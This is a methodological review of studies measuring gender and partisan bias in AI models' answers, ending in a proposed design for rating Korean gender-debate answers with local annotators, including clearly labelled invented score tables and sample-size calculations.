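A model can take a side in the gender dispute even when nobody has asked it a political question. *AI progresses, but old gender biases about mothers and fathers remain* (Kim, 2025), an article in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, describes an experiment that Oh Hye-yeon, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, presented in August 2025. Oh's team imagined a married couple, both judges, whose child falls ill. They asked GPT-4o repeatedly, and separately for each parent, whether the job or the child should come first. It told the father to put his role as a judge first every time. It was more likely to tell the mother to put motherhood first, though Kim gives no percentage for her. When the team asked about a pair of teachers with elderly parents, GPT-4o more often told the man that his job mattered more and the woman that her duty as a daughter did.

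The team also asked models 50 times for a story about a man and a woman who leave graduate school, one to marry and adopt a child and the other to join an uncle's business. Depending on the model, 32% to 45% of the stories had the woman marrying and the man going into business. Oh treats this as the rate of gender bias. But if the prompt left open who did which, an unbiased model would write the stereotyped version half the time, so the figure is hard to interpret. The advice to the two judges is much stronger evidence, because only the parent's sex differs.

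*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from KAIST, gave ten models 13,914 short stories in English. In each story the narrator has two roles that clash, such as parent and police officer, and the model must say which to put first. The researchers varied how urgent each duty was, to see whether the models responded to the situation or just favoured certain roles. They then calculated a weight for each role from the models' choices, using the same kind of formula that developers use to fit a reward model. When they compared the average weights of male, female and neutral family roles, GPT-4.1 gave 34.5% of the total to male roles such as father, 29.3% to female roles and 36.2% to neutral roles such as parent, and it ranked "husband" above "wife".

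GPT-4.1 gave a man's family duties more weight than a woman's, roughly the opposite of GPT-4o's answers to the two judges. The same pattern appeared when users stated their sex. Family roles had 16.3% of the weight across all areas of life when the model had no information about the user, 26.7% when the user was a man, and 18.6% when the user was a woman. The two experiments used different models, roles and wording, so both results could be right. But the answers to the judges alone don't show that AI models in general steer mothers toward home and fathers toward work.

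Both experiments also force a choice that a sensible adviser would often avoid. An assistant in ordinary use could ask whether the other parent is free, or how serious the fever is. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their design ignores cultural differences, for instance in what children owe their parents. Neither experiment included questions about quotas, pay or the ministry, so the results don't show how a model would answer a political question.

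An assistant's personal advice affects whether Koreans would find it fair. An assistant could give a balanced account of the complaint that employers expect women to do the caring, then tell a judge to quit her job because she is a mother. A father who wants to look after his child would also have grounds for complaint if the same assistant always told him to go back to work. A test that asks only about policy would miss both problems. Developers could catch them fairly easily with pairs of Korean questions that are identical except for the sex of the person asking.

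## Studies in which people rate an assistant's political answers

Three large American studies have tested whether people on each side find an assistant's political answers fair. People judged which party an answer favoured in one study, whether they approved of it in another, and whether it included their own view in the third. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

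### Which party an answer seems to favour

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked whether each answer favoured one of the two main parties. An answer's perceived slant is the average of these judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, or 18 each.

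One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should be abolished, partly because an execution leaves no second chance. Readers rated this answer as left-leaning. Harrison (2025) points out in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the answer mentioned neither the victims' families nor deterrence.

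On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in answers from all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a milder one in answers from seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant because the hostile media effect can't explain them. That effect would lead a committed Democrat to see an even-handed answer as biased against Democrats, but many Democrats thought the answers favoured their own side.

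These results describe models from early 2025. The researchers repeated the study late that summer. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, readers then judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models and Google's Gemini the only one without a noticeable lean. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Later versions may behave differently. In June 2026 The Washington Post classified newer models' answers itself instead of asking readers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in that test, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often.

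The format of the answers also affects such results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of the newspaper's test posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the share of ChatGPT's answers giving only the left's view fell to 62% without the test's 30-word limit, and to 34% without its system prompt. Thirty words may be too few for a model to present a second side.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. Readers then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and thought the answers were better. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer now included strong arguments from both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided. The neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", which is a little worrying because those words are just as common in answers that politely avoid the question. A reply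 that only called the death penalty complex would be useless even though it favoured neither party.

Stray and colleagues also object to measuring slant alone, because a refusal can have no slant and still not win people's approval. How much refusals annoy people seems to depend on the person. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment on refusals in general, frequent refusals did not significantly worsen opinions on average, but they did among people who scored high on need for closure, a strong dislike of being left without a definite answer. Someone who asks whether Korea is unfair to women may well want a definite answer.

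How slanted an answer seems also depends on what people believe about the chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American experiment with 2,144 people in which warnings about bias made members of both parties more likely to think that a chatbot leaned towards the other party. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall partly avoided this problem by hiding the models' names. A Korean who knows that an American company made the chatbot, or that the government paid for it, might rate the same sentences differently.

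Hall's newsletter also gives more detail on Americans' preference for less slanted answers. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party's supporters did, but both groups and independents gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people liked those answers because they lacked a slant. The same people judged slant and quality, and someone who thinks an answer is bad may call it slanted for that reason.

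### Approval from people on each side of an issue

Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of an answer, and grouped them by their position on the issue instead of by party. On affirmative action, for example, one group generally favoured such programmes for women and minorities and the other generally opposed them. Party or ideology would have been a poor substitute, even in the United States. Most participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues they were given, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide.

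Their standard for a neutral answer is maximum equal approval, which takes two steps to find. Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that one side gives to answer *y* to question *x*, and let s₂(x, y) be the other side's. The first step is to discard every answer that another answer beats for one side without doing worse for the other. What remains is the Pareto frontier:

P(x) = {y : no y′ has s₁(x, y′) ≥ s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y′) ≥ s₂(x, y), with at least one of them strictly greater}

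The second step is to choose the most evenly liked answer on the frontier:

y* = the y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose a Korean asks whether the country should abolish the gender ministry, and researchers test four answers. All scores here are invented.

| Answer | Approval from people who would abolish it | Approval from people who would keep it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
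| A argues for abolition | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B argues for keeping it | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| C gives both cases | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| D says the subject is sensitive and stops | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A, B and C are on the frontier because no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. Of those three, C has the smallest difference, so it is selected. A rule based only on equality would select D, which has the smallest difference of all, but D is not on the frontier because both sides prefer C to it.

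The result depends on which answers the researchers test. If nobody had written C, the empty answer, D, would have been on the frontier, since A and B each please one side less than D does, and D would have won. In theory every answer has endless small variations, so the frontier should be a continuous curve that crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, but researchers can only find the best of the answers they have.

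Stray and colleagues collected ten questions on each of 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Nearly all the questions were adapted from Reddit posts, and they ranged from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. The researchers tested eight answers to each question, or 1,600 in total. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all models from spring 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced.

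The researchers created the balanced answer by having GPT-5.4 shorten its two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length and add an opening and a closing that took no side. They varied which side came first. The 7,434 participants each read four answers, one on each of four issues, and rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each answer or the AI behind it, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

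| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the best equal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
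| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

A score of 0.68 falls between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75), and is not the percentage of people who approved. The balanced answers therefore earned mild approval from both sides, which is still a good result on subjects like abortion and deportation. They were the best equal answer on 60% of the issues. Compared with GPT's default answers, they scored 0.08 higher with conservatives and only 0.03 lower with liberals.

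Grok's default shows why equal approval from both sides isn't enough. The two sides liked it about equally, but both liked the balanced answer more, and Grok reached the frontier on only one issue in twenty. Its leanings on individual issues also cancelled out in the average, much as they did in the Polar tests of Korean content. Liberals liked Grok's answers better on abortion and a universal basic income, while conservatives liked them better on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four defaults were more popular with liberals overall, but on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, most of the defaults did better with conservatives.

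The averages over 20 issues are much more reliable than the result for any one issue. Each type of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, roughly 93 from each side. Ratings on a five-point scale often vary enough that an average from that many people has a margin of error of about 0.06. When two answers are close on an issue, chance could determine which one rates higher. A Korean study of the gender ministry alone would need many more people per answer.

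### What balance costs

On average, people in this study only slightly preferred answers that agreed with them to balanced ones, which may ease a company's worry that users will abandon a balanced assistant. Conservatives gave the conservative case 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, and liberals gave the liberal case 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69, so both groups rated the balanced answer less than 10% lower. Higher approval was also associated with more trust in the AI and more willingness to use it again.

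On some issues balance led to a much larger loss, 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services and 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues say that these people objected to the other side being included at all, since each side had a paragraph. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but equal length doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, and GPT may have written a weaker case against abortion than an opponent of abortion would have. A Korean developer couldn't assume that the average loss would apply to a question about the Gangnam murder, because some women may not accept that there is another legitimate side.

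The choice of survey question also affects the results. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", agreement fell by no more than 2% between answers that took the reader's side and balanced ones. People found an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that gave both cases. A developer who asked only young Korean men whether an answer was fair would learn little, because they might call a one-sided answer fair if it favored their side. The developer would also need ratings of the same answer from people who disagree with them.

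More generally, people's ratings on all seven statements were correlated. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that the statements measure one stable thing, and they cite similar findings about how people judge newspapers. It could also mean that people have a single overall reaction to an answer and express it whichever statement they are given, in which case a rating of "fair" is not much more informative than a rating of "good".

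Strong dislike was rare, at 4% of readings for balanced answers, 7% for defaults and 14% for one-sided answers. A model sorted readers' written comments by complaint. Readers complained of one-sidedness in 45% of the comments on balanced answers they disliked, even though these answers gave each side the same space. They called the text unclear in 20% of these comments, compared with 10% for disliked defaults, and complained of false balance in 10%, compared with 6%.

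Some readers wanted the assistant to take a position. Among comments on default answers that people liked, 20% praised a reasoned stance, and one reader was glad that Grok had answered a question about gun control immediately "without trying to sugar-coat it". An American who read an answer in favour of diversity programmes disliked that it "targeted women and not other people", a complaint similar to one made in the Korean argument.

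Charged prompts got worse results than neutral ones on the same issues, particularly when the model gave its default answer, so it makes sense to test with questions like "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" as well as survey questions. But the participants were rating replies to questions somebody else had written. A person who finds such a question offensive may mark down any calm reply to it, while the person who typed it may mark down a reply that corrects the premise. The study doesn't separate these reactions, and a developer would want to know which one its model was causing.

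### Whether people find their own view in the answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured something else: how many of the public's viewpoints an answer represents. They used Sorensen and colleagues' idea of an Overton window, W(x), the set of reasonable answers to question *x*. If M(x) is the set of viewpoints that model M's answer covers,

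coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

where the sum runs over every viewpoint *y* in the window and the term in braces is 1 if the answer covers *y* and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so a perfect score is 1. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by popularity. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position, so on this version the same answer would score about 0.66.

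Each of 1,208 Americans got three of 60 questions, wrote their own view on each, and voted on at least ten statements by other people. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint. Participants also read eight models' answers to each of their questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average of at least 4, which meant "mostly represented".

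The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Combining all eight models' answers to a question would still leave out about 31% of the viewpoints. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, which is what an imaginary answer would score if it satisfied only the largest group on every question.

Some of this is due to the high threshold of 4 out of 5, and some to small groups. About 60 people rated the answers to each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them would have had about three raters, and one harsh rater could determine whether the answer counted as covering it. The ranking of the models was stable when the researchers changed the threshold, but the score for a single rare viewpoint deserves little weight.

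Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant ratings from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies used. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions and was rated the second most slanted model in the earlier study. This may be because bland, middling answers avoid offending people without representing many people's views. With only seven models, though, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

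OvertonScore conflicts more clearly with maximum equal approval. As Stray and colleagues point out, adding a perspective can never lower an OvertonScore, but it can lower approval by making an answer longer or by including something a reader dislikes. The Korean poll question, for example, asked whether society is better for women, for men or for neither. An answer that gave only the first two views would cover two thirds of the window, and adding the third would raise coverage to 1. But if researchers had recruited only the two opposing camps, and both found the extra paragraph evasive, maximum equal approval would favour leaving it out. The method allows for more than two groups, so researchers could count people who see no difference as a separate side, but they would have to decide to do so before recruiting anyone.

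Coverage also has a weakness, because an answer can represent everybody and still contain nonsense. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, argues that a test of coverage must also check whether the viewpoints are valid, and that it matters who proposed them. It suggests letting the set of viewpoints vary between groups. In Korea, young women and young men could each list the views they think an answer should contain, and an assistant would get a separate score for each list.

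### Simulated readers

Surveying thousands of people about every new model is too expensive, so researchers want to use a model to predict the ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and some of their ratings, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Predictions made by averaging the participant's ratings of the other seven answers were off by 0.70, so the model added little.

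They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores from people and scores from Gemini. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept the human scores for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. The rank correlation between all eight of Gemini's scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. The largest disagreement was over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first in Gemini's predictions and seventh in people's ratings.

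*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found a starker difference between real and simulated readers. The researchers had an AI remove bias from left-leaning news articles and showed the results to conservatives. These readers saw no significant improvement in bias, trustworthiness or comprehensiveness, and were no more open to the article's perspective. Simulated readers with matching profiles showed improvement on all four measures, so a developer who tested the rewriting only on them would have thought it worked. Free Systems also reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of real Americans. Stray and colleagues suggest building synthetic respondents for their own test, but only after checking them against the human results.

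### Approval and accuracy

People can approve of a false answer. Suppose a fifth answer to the question about the gender ministry, E, falsely claimed that the parties had just agreed on a reform that gives both camps what they want. It might score 0.80 with each side and easily beat C.

Stray and colleagues accept that approval is different from truth, and give several replies. They chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust. Their most interesting reply is that each side will penalize misleading claims that favor the other. If an answer makes a misleading case for abolishing the ministry, people who want to keep it will mark it down, so the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides should be one without the misleading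 claim. They cite research in which political motives helped crowds check facts.

This should work when a false claim hurts one side and people on that side can tell it is false. It would not catch E, which hurts neither side, or a wrong date for the Constitutional Court's ruling on veterans' points, which few readers would notice. The participants read short answers and had little reason to look anything up. The method could also discourage an assistant from stating a true fact that embarrasses both camps, since neither would object if it were left out. Stray and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether their criterion makes answers more accurate. A simple experiment would be to put one false statistic into half the copies of a balanced answer and see whether either side's approval fell.

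Until somebody does that, accuracy has to be tested separately. Hall makes a similar argument, citing a February 2024 exchange in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. A developer could first remove candidate answers that contain errors, then look for maximum equal approval among the rest. E would drop out and C would win again. Checking for errors is harder where experts disagree, as they do about the causes of the pay gap.

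Sources would help readers check some of an answer themselves. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a voting-advice chatbot said it had to be neutral for them to trust it, but they also wanted proof and valued being able to trace a claim to a primary source. The balanced answers in the PARETO dataset were limited to 150 words, which left little room for sources. Only 3% of the favourable comments about these answers mentioned evidence, compared with 10% of those about the default answers.

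Another worry is that repeating a bad idea will spread it, even in a balanced answer. Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy has already spread, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy. They make an exception for incitement to imminent violence. Their reply is persuasive in the case of the gender ministry, because a president has campaigned to abolish it and an assistant could hardly keep the idea quiet.

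### Raters outside the United States

All three studies used American participants. The closest comparison from elsewhere is MJRC's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, which covers 30 combinations of country and topic in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil but not South Korea. Its topics, which include caste and secularism, suit the countries much better than a translated American list would. But experts judged the chatbots' answers against a short expert-written baseline. Experts are more likely than ordinary readers to notice a missing fact, but their judgments don't show whether people on opposing sides would approve of an answer.

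Maximum equal approval can be used outside the United States, since it requires only a disputed question, several candidate answers and enough people on each side to rate them. Stray and colleagues found raters fairly easily because Prolific, the online panel they used, already had a political label for each American on it. But conservatives were slow to sign up, and the researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to get enough of them. Political labels would be less useful for the Korean gender dispute, where researchers would have to ask people for their positions directly.

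## Measuring perceived partisanship with local annotators

Researchers have to show young Korean women and men the same answer on gender and ask both groups whether it takes a side. They need local annotators, meaning people from the country who know its disputes and rate answers in its language. There seems to be no well-known published study of this kind on Korean gender questions, though a smaller one may exist.

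A developer who wants to know what Koreans think of its model's answers would have to design a new study, because the closest Korean datasets each lack something essential. In *SQuARe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) had 258 crowd workers judge whether a model's answers to sensitive questions were acceptable. But only three workers judged each answer, too few to compare women with men, and the majority decided. *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection* (2020) labeled gender bias in comments on entertainment news the same way. In *From Ground Trust to Truth*, Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 9.28 million comments on Korean political news, but language models rated the offensiveness of nearly all of them.

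### Collecting real questions

Lee and colleagues used Naver's language model HyperCLOVA to write their dataset's questions from news headlines and the titles of public petitions. The topics are realistic, but the wording can be formal, as in "Should school meals be free of charge?" Someone who is angry about quotas is unlikely to phrase a question that way. Stray and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by keeping the language of real Reddit posts, although they had to write a neutral post on school vouchers because they found no suitable one.

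A Korean study could do the same with local forums, as long as it draws on places where women gather as well as places where men do. These two charged prompts are invented:

> Why do women get a quota when men lose eighteen months to the army and get nothing?

> Why do men whine about quotas when they still have nearly all the top jobs?

More than a quarter of the 2024 comments that Yu and colleagues collected come from December, when President Yoon declared martial law, so a random sample would contain many comments about that crisis. Gender is also not among the dataset's six news topics. It would be better to choose the issues first and then look for questions about each one across a whole year.

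### Finding the dividing question

Researchers then need a survey question that sorts raters into sides. For gun control, Stray and colleagues compared three questions that American pollsters had asked for years. They based theirs on the one that made people choose between protecting gun rights and controlling gun ownership, because those positions were distinct and the question had appeared in 39 surveys.

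The question that Hankook Research and *Sisa IN* asked in 2025 would work well for Korean quotas, since most young men disagreed with a quota for high public positions and most young women agreed. Asking whether women are "socially weak" would also divide people, but many dislike the expression itself, so their answers would reflect that dislike as well as their position.

Conscription and the gender ministry need separate questions, because people who agree on one issue often disagree on another. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked Americans which YouTube comments on political news were offensive. Independents agreed considerably with Republicans about comments on abortion, but little or not at all about comments on guns.

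Stray and colleagues gave participants two positions to choose from. That would be a mistake when asking which sex has a better life in Korea, where 37% of adults see no difference. Forcing these adults to choose would put people with no grievance into both camps and make the camps look more alike than they are.

Raters should state their political position before they read an answer, since the answer might change it. But having just declared a side may make them read more like partisans. Asking about positions in a separate survey a week earlier would reduce that problem.

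### Choosing the raters

An open invitation rarely produces a balanced panel. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' pilot, 66% of the raters were Democrats, 23% were Republicans and 11% were Independents. If three people from that pool judged each comment, as in the Korean datasets, Democrats would have a majority about 73% of the time:

0.66³ + 3 × 0.66² × 0.34 ≈ 0.73

The researchers therefore reserved places for at least six people from each group on every comment. The groups still disagreed a lot. Agreement was highest between Democrats and Independents, with a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, Democrats marked a comment playing down covid deaths as offensive, but Republicans did not.

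The same problem can arise with annotators' sex in a small panel. *MISO-BR* (2026), a Brazilian dataset of misogynistic comments, used three annotators, only one of them a woman, and acknowledges this as a limitation. Under majority voting, the other two could outvote her on any comment. The three disagreed on 129 of 816 comments, including "Que mulher besta!!", roughly "What a silly woman!!"

It is less clear that women and men generally judge texts differently. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found no significant difference between their ratings of offensiveness. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes a study in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 German assertions about women consistently, especially the most misogynistic ones.

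Raters' beliefs may matter more than their race. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that white and Black raters considered tweets in African American English about equally offensive, while conservatives and people with more traditional values found them more offensive than other raters did. Traits can also matter only in combination. *Who and What?* (2026) found no effect of any single rater characteristic in a large hate speech dataset, but a strong effect of ideology and age together.

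These studies are about insults, and a man and a woman can agree that a slur is offensive while disagreeing about quotas. The studies are still a good reason to recruit by sex, age and issue position together, because researchers who record only sex can't tell whether young men dislike an answer because they are men or because most of them oppose quotas.

It is also hard to predict which judgements will divide a panel. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026), one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each of 2,000 comments about covid vaccines. The raters' party had no significant effect on whether they thought a comment expressed regret, where one might expect a difference, but it did affect whom they thought the comment was about, such as the writer or somebody else. A pilot with a few dozen people from each Korean group would predict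 such divisions better than the researchers' intuition.

### Hiding the model and wording the questions

Raters should not know which company's model wrote an answer, because what they have heard about a chatbot affects how biased they think it is. After the warnings in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Democrats and Republicans no longer differed significantly in how often they thought ChatGPT favoured the other party. Removing the name may not be enough, because models also format their answers in recognisable ways. Stray and colleagues removed bold type and headings before showing the answers.

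The two main rating questions can be short. For approval, raters say how much they agree with "I approve of this answer". For slant, they say whether the answer favours supporters of the quota, opponents or neither, and how strongly. Naming the sides is safer than asking whether the answer is "biased" or "sexist", because people mean different things by those words.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ratings of bias depend on the definition raters are given. In the study, 354 Americans rated news articles for four types of bias on a six-point scale, with randomly varied definitions. For bias in language, average ratings differed by about 0.8 points between a definition about loaded words and one about demeaning labels. The largest difference between definitions was about 0.3 points for gender bias and 0.2 for political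 bias. Making a definition longer without changing its meaning had little effect.

Even raters with the same definition of gender bias hardly agreed about individual articles. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.11, compared with 0.56 for political bias. This may be partly because most articles received low ratings for gender bias, which leaves less variation for raters to agree on.

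In Korea, the result could depend on how sexism or hate speech is defined. The instructions in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) define sexism as abuse or negative sentiment directed at women, and exempt criticism of feminism as a theory. Under that definition, a post mocking conscripts as worthless men would not be sexist. *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification* (2022) describes the argument that hostility to men differs from misogyny because men have more power, but uses a broader definition under which such a post can count as hate speech. Each definition would seem partisan to many people on the other side of the dispute.

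Examples can steer raters just as definitions do. Yu and colleagues gave their models labelled sample comments. One said that people support the People Power Party only because they can't stand Lee Jae-myung, and another asked whether a politician was the man who had to be dragged out of the National Assembly. They labelled the first offensive and the second inoffensive, but a reader could easily argue for the reverse.

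Raters also need to say whether the assistant addressed the question. Lee and colleagues wanted answers that were harmless but not evasive, yet one of their acceptable answers on free school meals says only that the issue is important and needs further discussion. Someone who asked about quotas and got that reply could reasonably call it a refusal.

### Reporting each group separately

Taking the majority vote discards disagreement among annotators, which is the information that matters most in a divided country. Lee and colleagues describe an answer recommending active government spending in an economic crisis that got one vote each for "acceptable", "not acceptable" and "cannot decide". Across the dataset, agreement on acceptability was only 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha. With three anonymous votes, nobody can tell whether annotators split because of their politics or because some were careless.

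A Korean study should therefore publish the average and spread of ratings for each group, along with the number of raters in it. If it also gives a national figure, it has to weight the groups by their share of the population, because it will have recruited extra people from the smaller ones.

### The hostile media effect

The hostile media effect leads people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as hostile. It got its name from a study in which pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched the same television reports on the 1982 massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports were biased against its side. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, reports that the effect is stronger among people with more extreme party loyalties and that discussion with like-minded people can amplify it. Young Koreans who argue about gender mainly on forums dominated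 by their side are therefore likely to show the effect.

A simple model shows what this does to slant ratings. Suppose that −1 means an answer strongly favours opponents of the quota and 1 means it strongly favours supporters. Let *t* be the rating that people with no stake in the matter would give, and let h₁ and h₂ be the hostile shifts among opponents and supporters. Then

opponents' rating = t + h₁

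supporters' rating = t − h₂

average of the two = t + (h₁ − h₂) / 2

If an answer is even-handed and both shifts are 0.2, opponents rate it 0.2, supporters rate it −0.2, and the average is correctly zero. If the opponents' shift is 0.4 instead, the average rises to 0.1, and the same answer appears to lean slightly towards supporters. A panel of only opponents would rate it 0.4.

Comparing two answers within one group removes the shift if it is the same for both answers. If opponents rate one answer 0.4 and another 0.1, the first probably leans further towards supporters, however suspicious these raters are. So it would help if everyone also rated one standard answer. Written comments help too, and Stray and colleagues required an explanation of at least 60 characters for each answer.

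Wessel and colleagues asked raters how much bias an article contained, not whom it favoured. Once they had accounted for the definitions, they found that raters' politics and attitudes to gender had almost no effect, within 0.10 points on the six-point scale. But a liberal who thinks an article is strongly biased to the right and a conservative who thinks it is strongly biased to the left would give it the same score. The hostile media effect could therefore be present without showing up in the scores, which is a good reason to ask raters about direction.

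### A worked Korean design

Suppose a user asks whether South Korea should have a gender quota for high public positions. Researchers test two answers. Answer A explains the case for the quota at length and mentions the objection in one sentence, while answer B gives each side a paragraph. Women and men aged 18 to 29 who have already stated their position on the quota each read one answer in Korean and rate their approval of it from 0 to 1. All the scores below are invented.

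| Group of raters | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Young men | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Everyone, half of them women | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Democratic voters, half of them women | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conservative voters, half of them women | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The overall averages are identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have no reason to prefer B. Balancing the panel by party doesn't help. If approval depends on sex and half of each party's raters are women, raters from both parties give A an average of 0.60, and A seems to please everyone equally.

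A panel that balanced parties but matched each party's sex ratio to real voting would do a little better. If equal numbers of young women and men voted, the 2025 exit poll implies that about 71% of young Democratic voters were women and 68% of young conservative voters were men. Democratic raters would then give A about 0.68 and conservative raters about 0.53. The researchers would see a gap of 0.15 between the parties, while the gap between women and men is 0.40.

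Grouping by sex alone can also mislead. Suppose that women who support the quota give A 0.90 and other women give it 0.63. Suppose also that men who oppose the quota give it 0.26 and other men give it 0.75. If 63% of the women support the quota and 71% of the men oppose it, as in the 2025 survey, these scores produce the same averages of 0.80 for women and 0.40 for men. But the men who don't oppose the quota like A better than the women who don't support it. The developer should look at how A presents the objection to quotas before looking at how it is worded for men.

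### How many raters the study needs

The number of raters depends on the smallest gap that researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the gap. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a gap that does exist. With a standard deviation of 0.30 and a gap of 0.05,

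n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² / 0.05² ≈ 565

Detecting a gap of 0.10 would require only about 141 people per group, and detecting one as large as answer A's 0.40 would require about nine. On the same assumptions, Stray and colleagues, who had about 93 raters per side for each type of answer on an issue, could reliably detect a gap of about 0.12, but not one much smaller.

Failing to find a gap doesn't prove that an answer pleases both groups equally, since the study may have been too small. To show that the gap is under 0.05 in either direction, researchers need an equivalence test, which takes about 617 people per group if the true gap is zero.

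Dividing raters by sex and by two positions on the quota makes four groups, or 2,260 people at 565 per group. Including an older age band doubles that to 4,520. Since 71% of young men oppose the quota, researchers would have to contact nearly 2,000 young men to find 565 who don't. Hankook Research's general poll of 1,000 adults included just 72 women under thirty, so finding 565 of them at that rate would require polling about 7,800 people. Each rater can judge answers on several issues, though, which spreads the recruiting effort across those issues.

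### Unrepresentative panels and strategic ratings

Most researchers would recruit through an online panel, and people who take surveys for money differ from the rest of the country. Stray and colleagues used political quotas, but their sample was still mostly female and younger than the American public. If women made up 70% of a Korean panel, answer A would average 0.68 and appear to beat B.

Quotas for sex would fix that, but the men and women on the panel could still differ from those in the population. For example, young men who spend their evenings on anti-feminist forums may never join a survey panel. Researchers can check for this by repeating a question from a good national poll. If half of the panel's young men oppose the quota policy but the poll found a larger share, the panel is probably missing some of the angriest ones.

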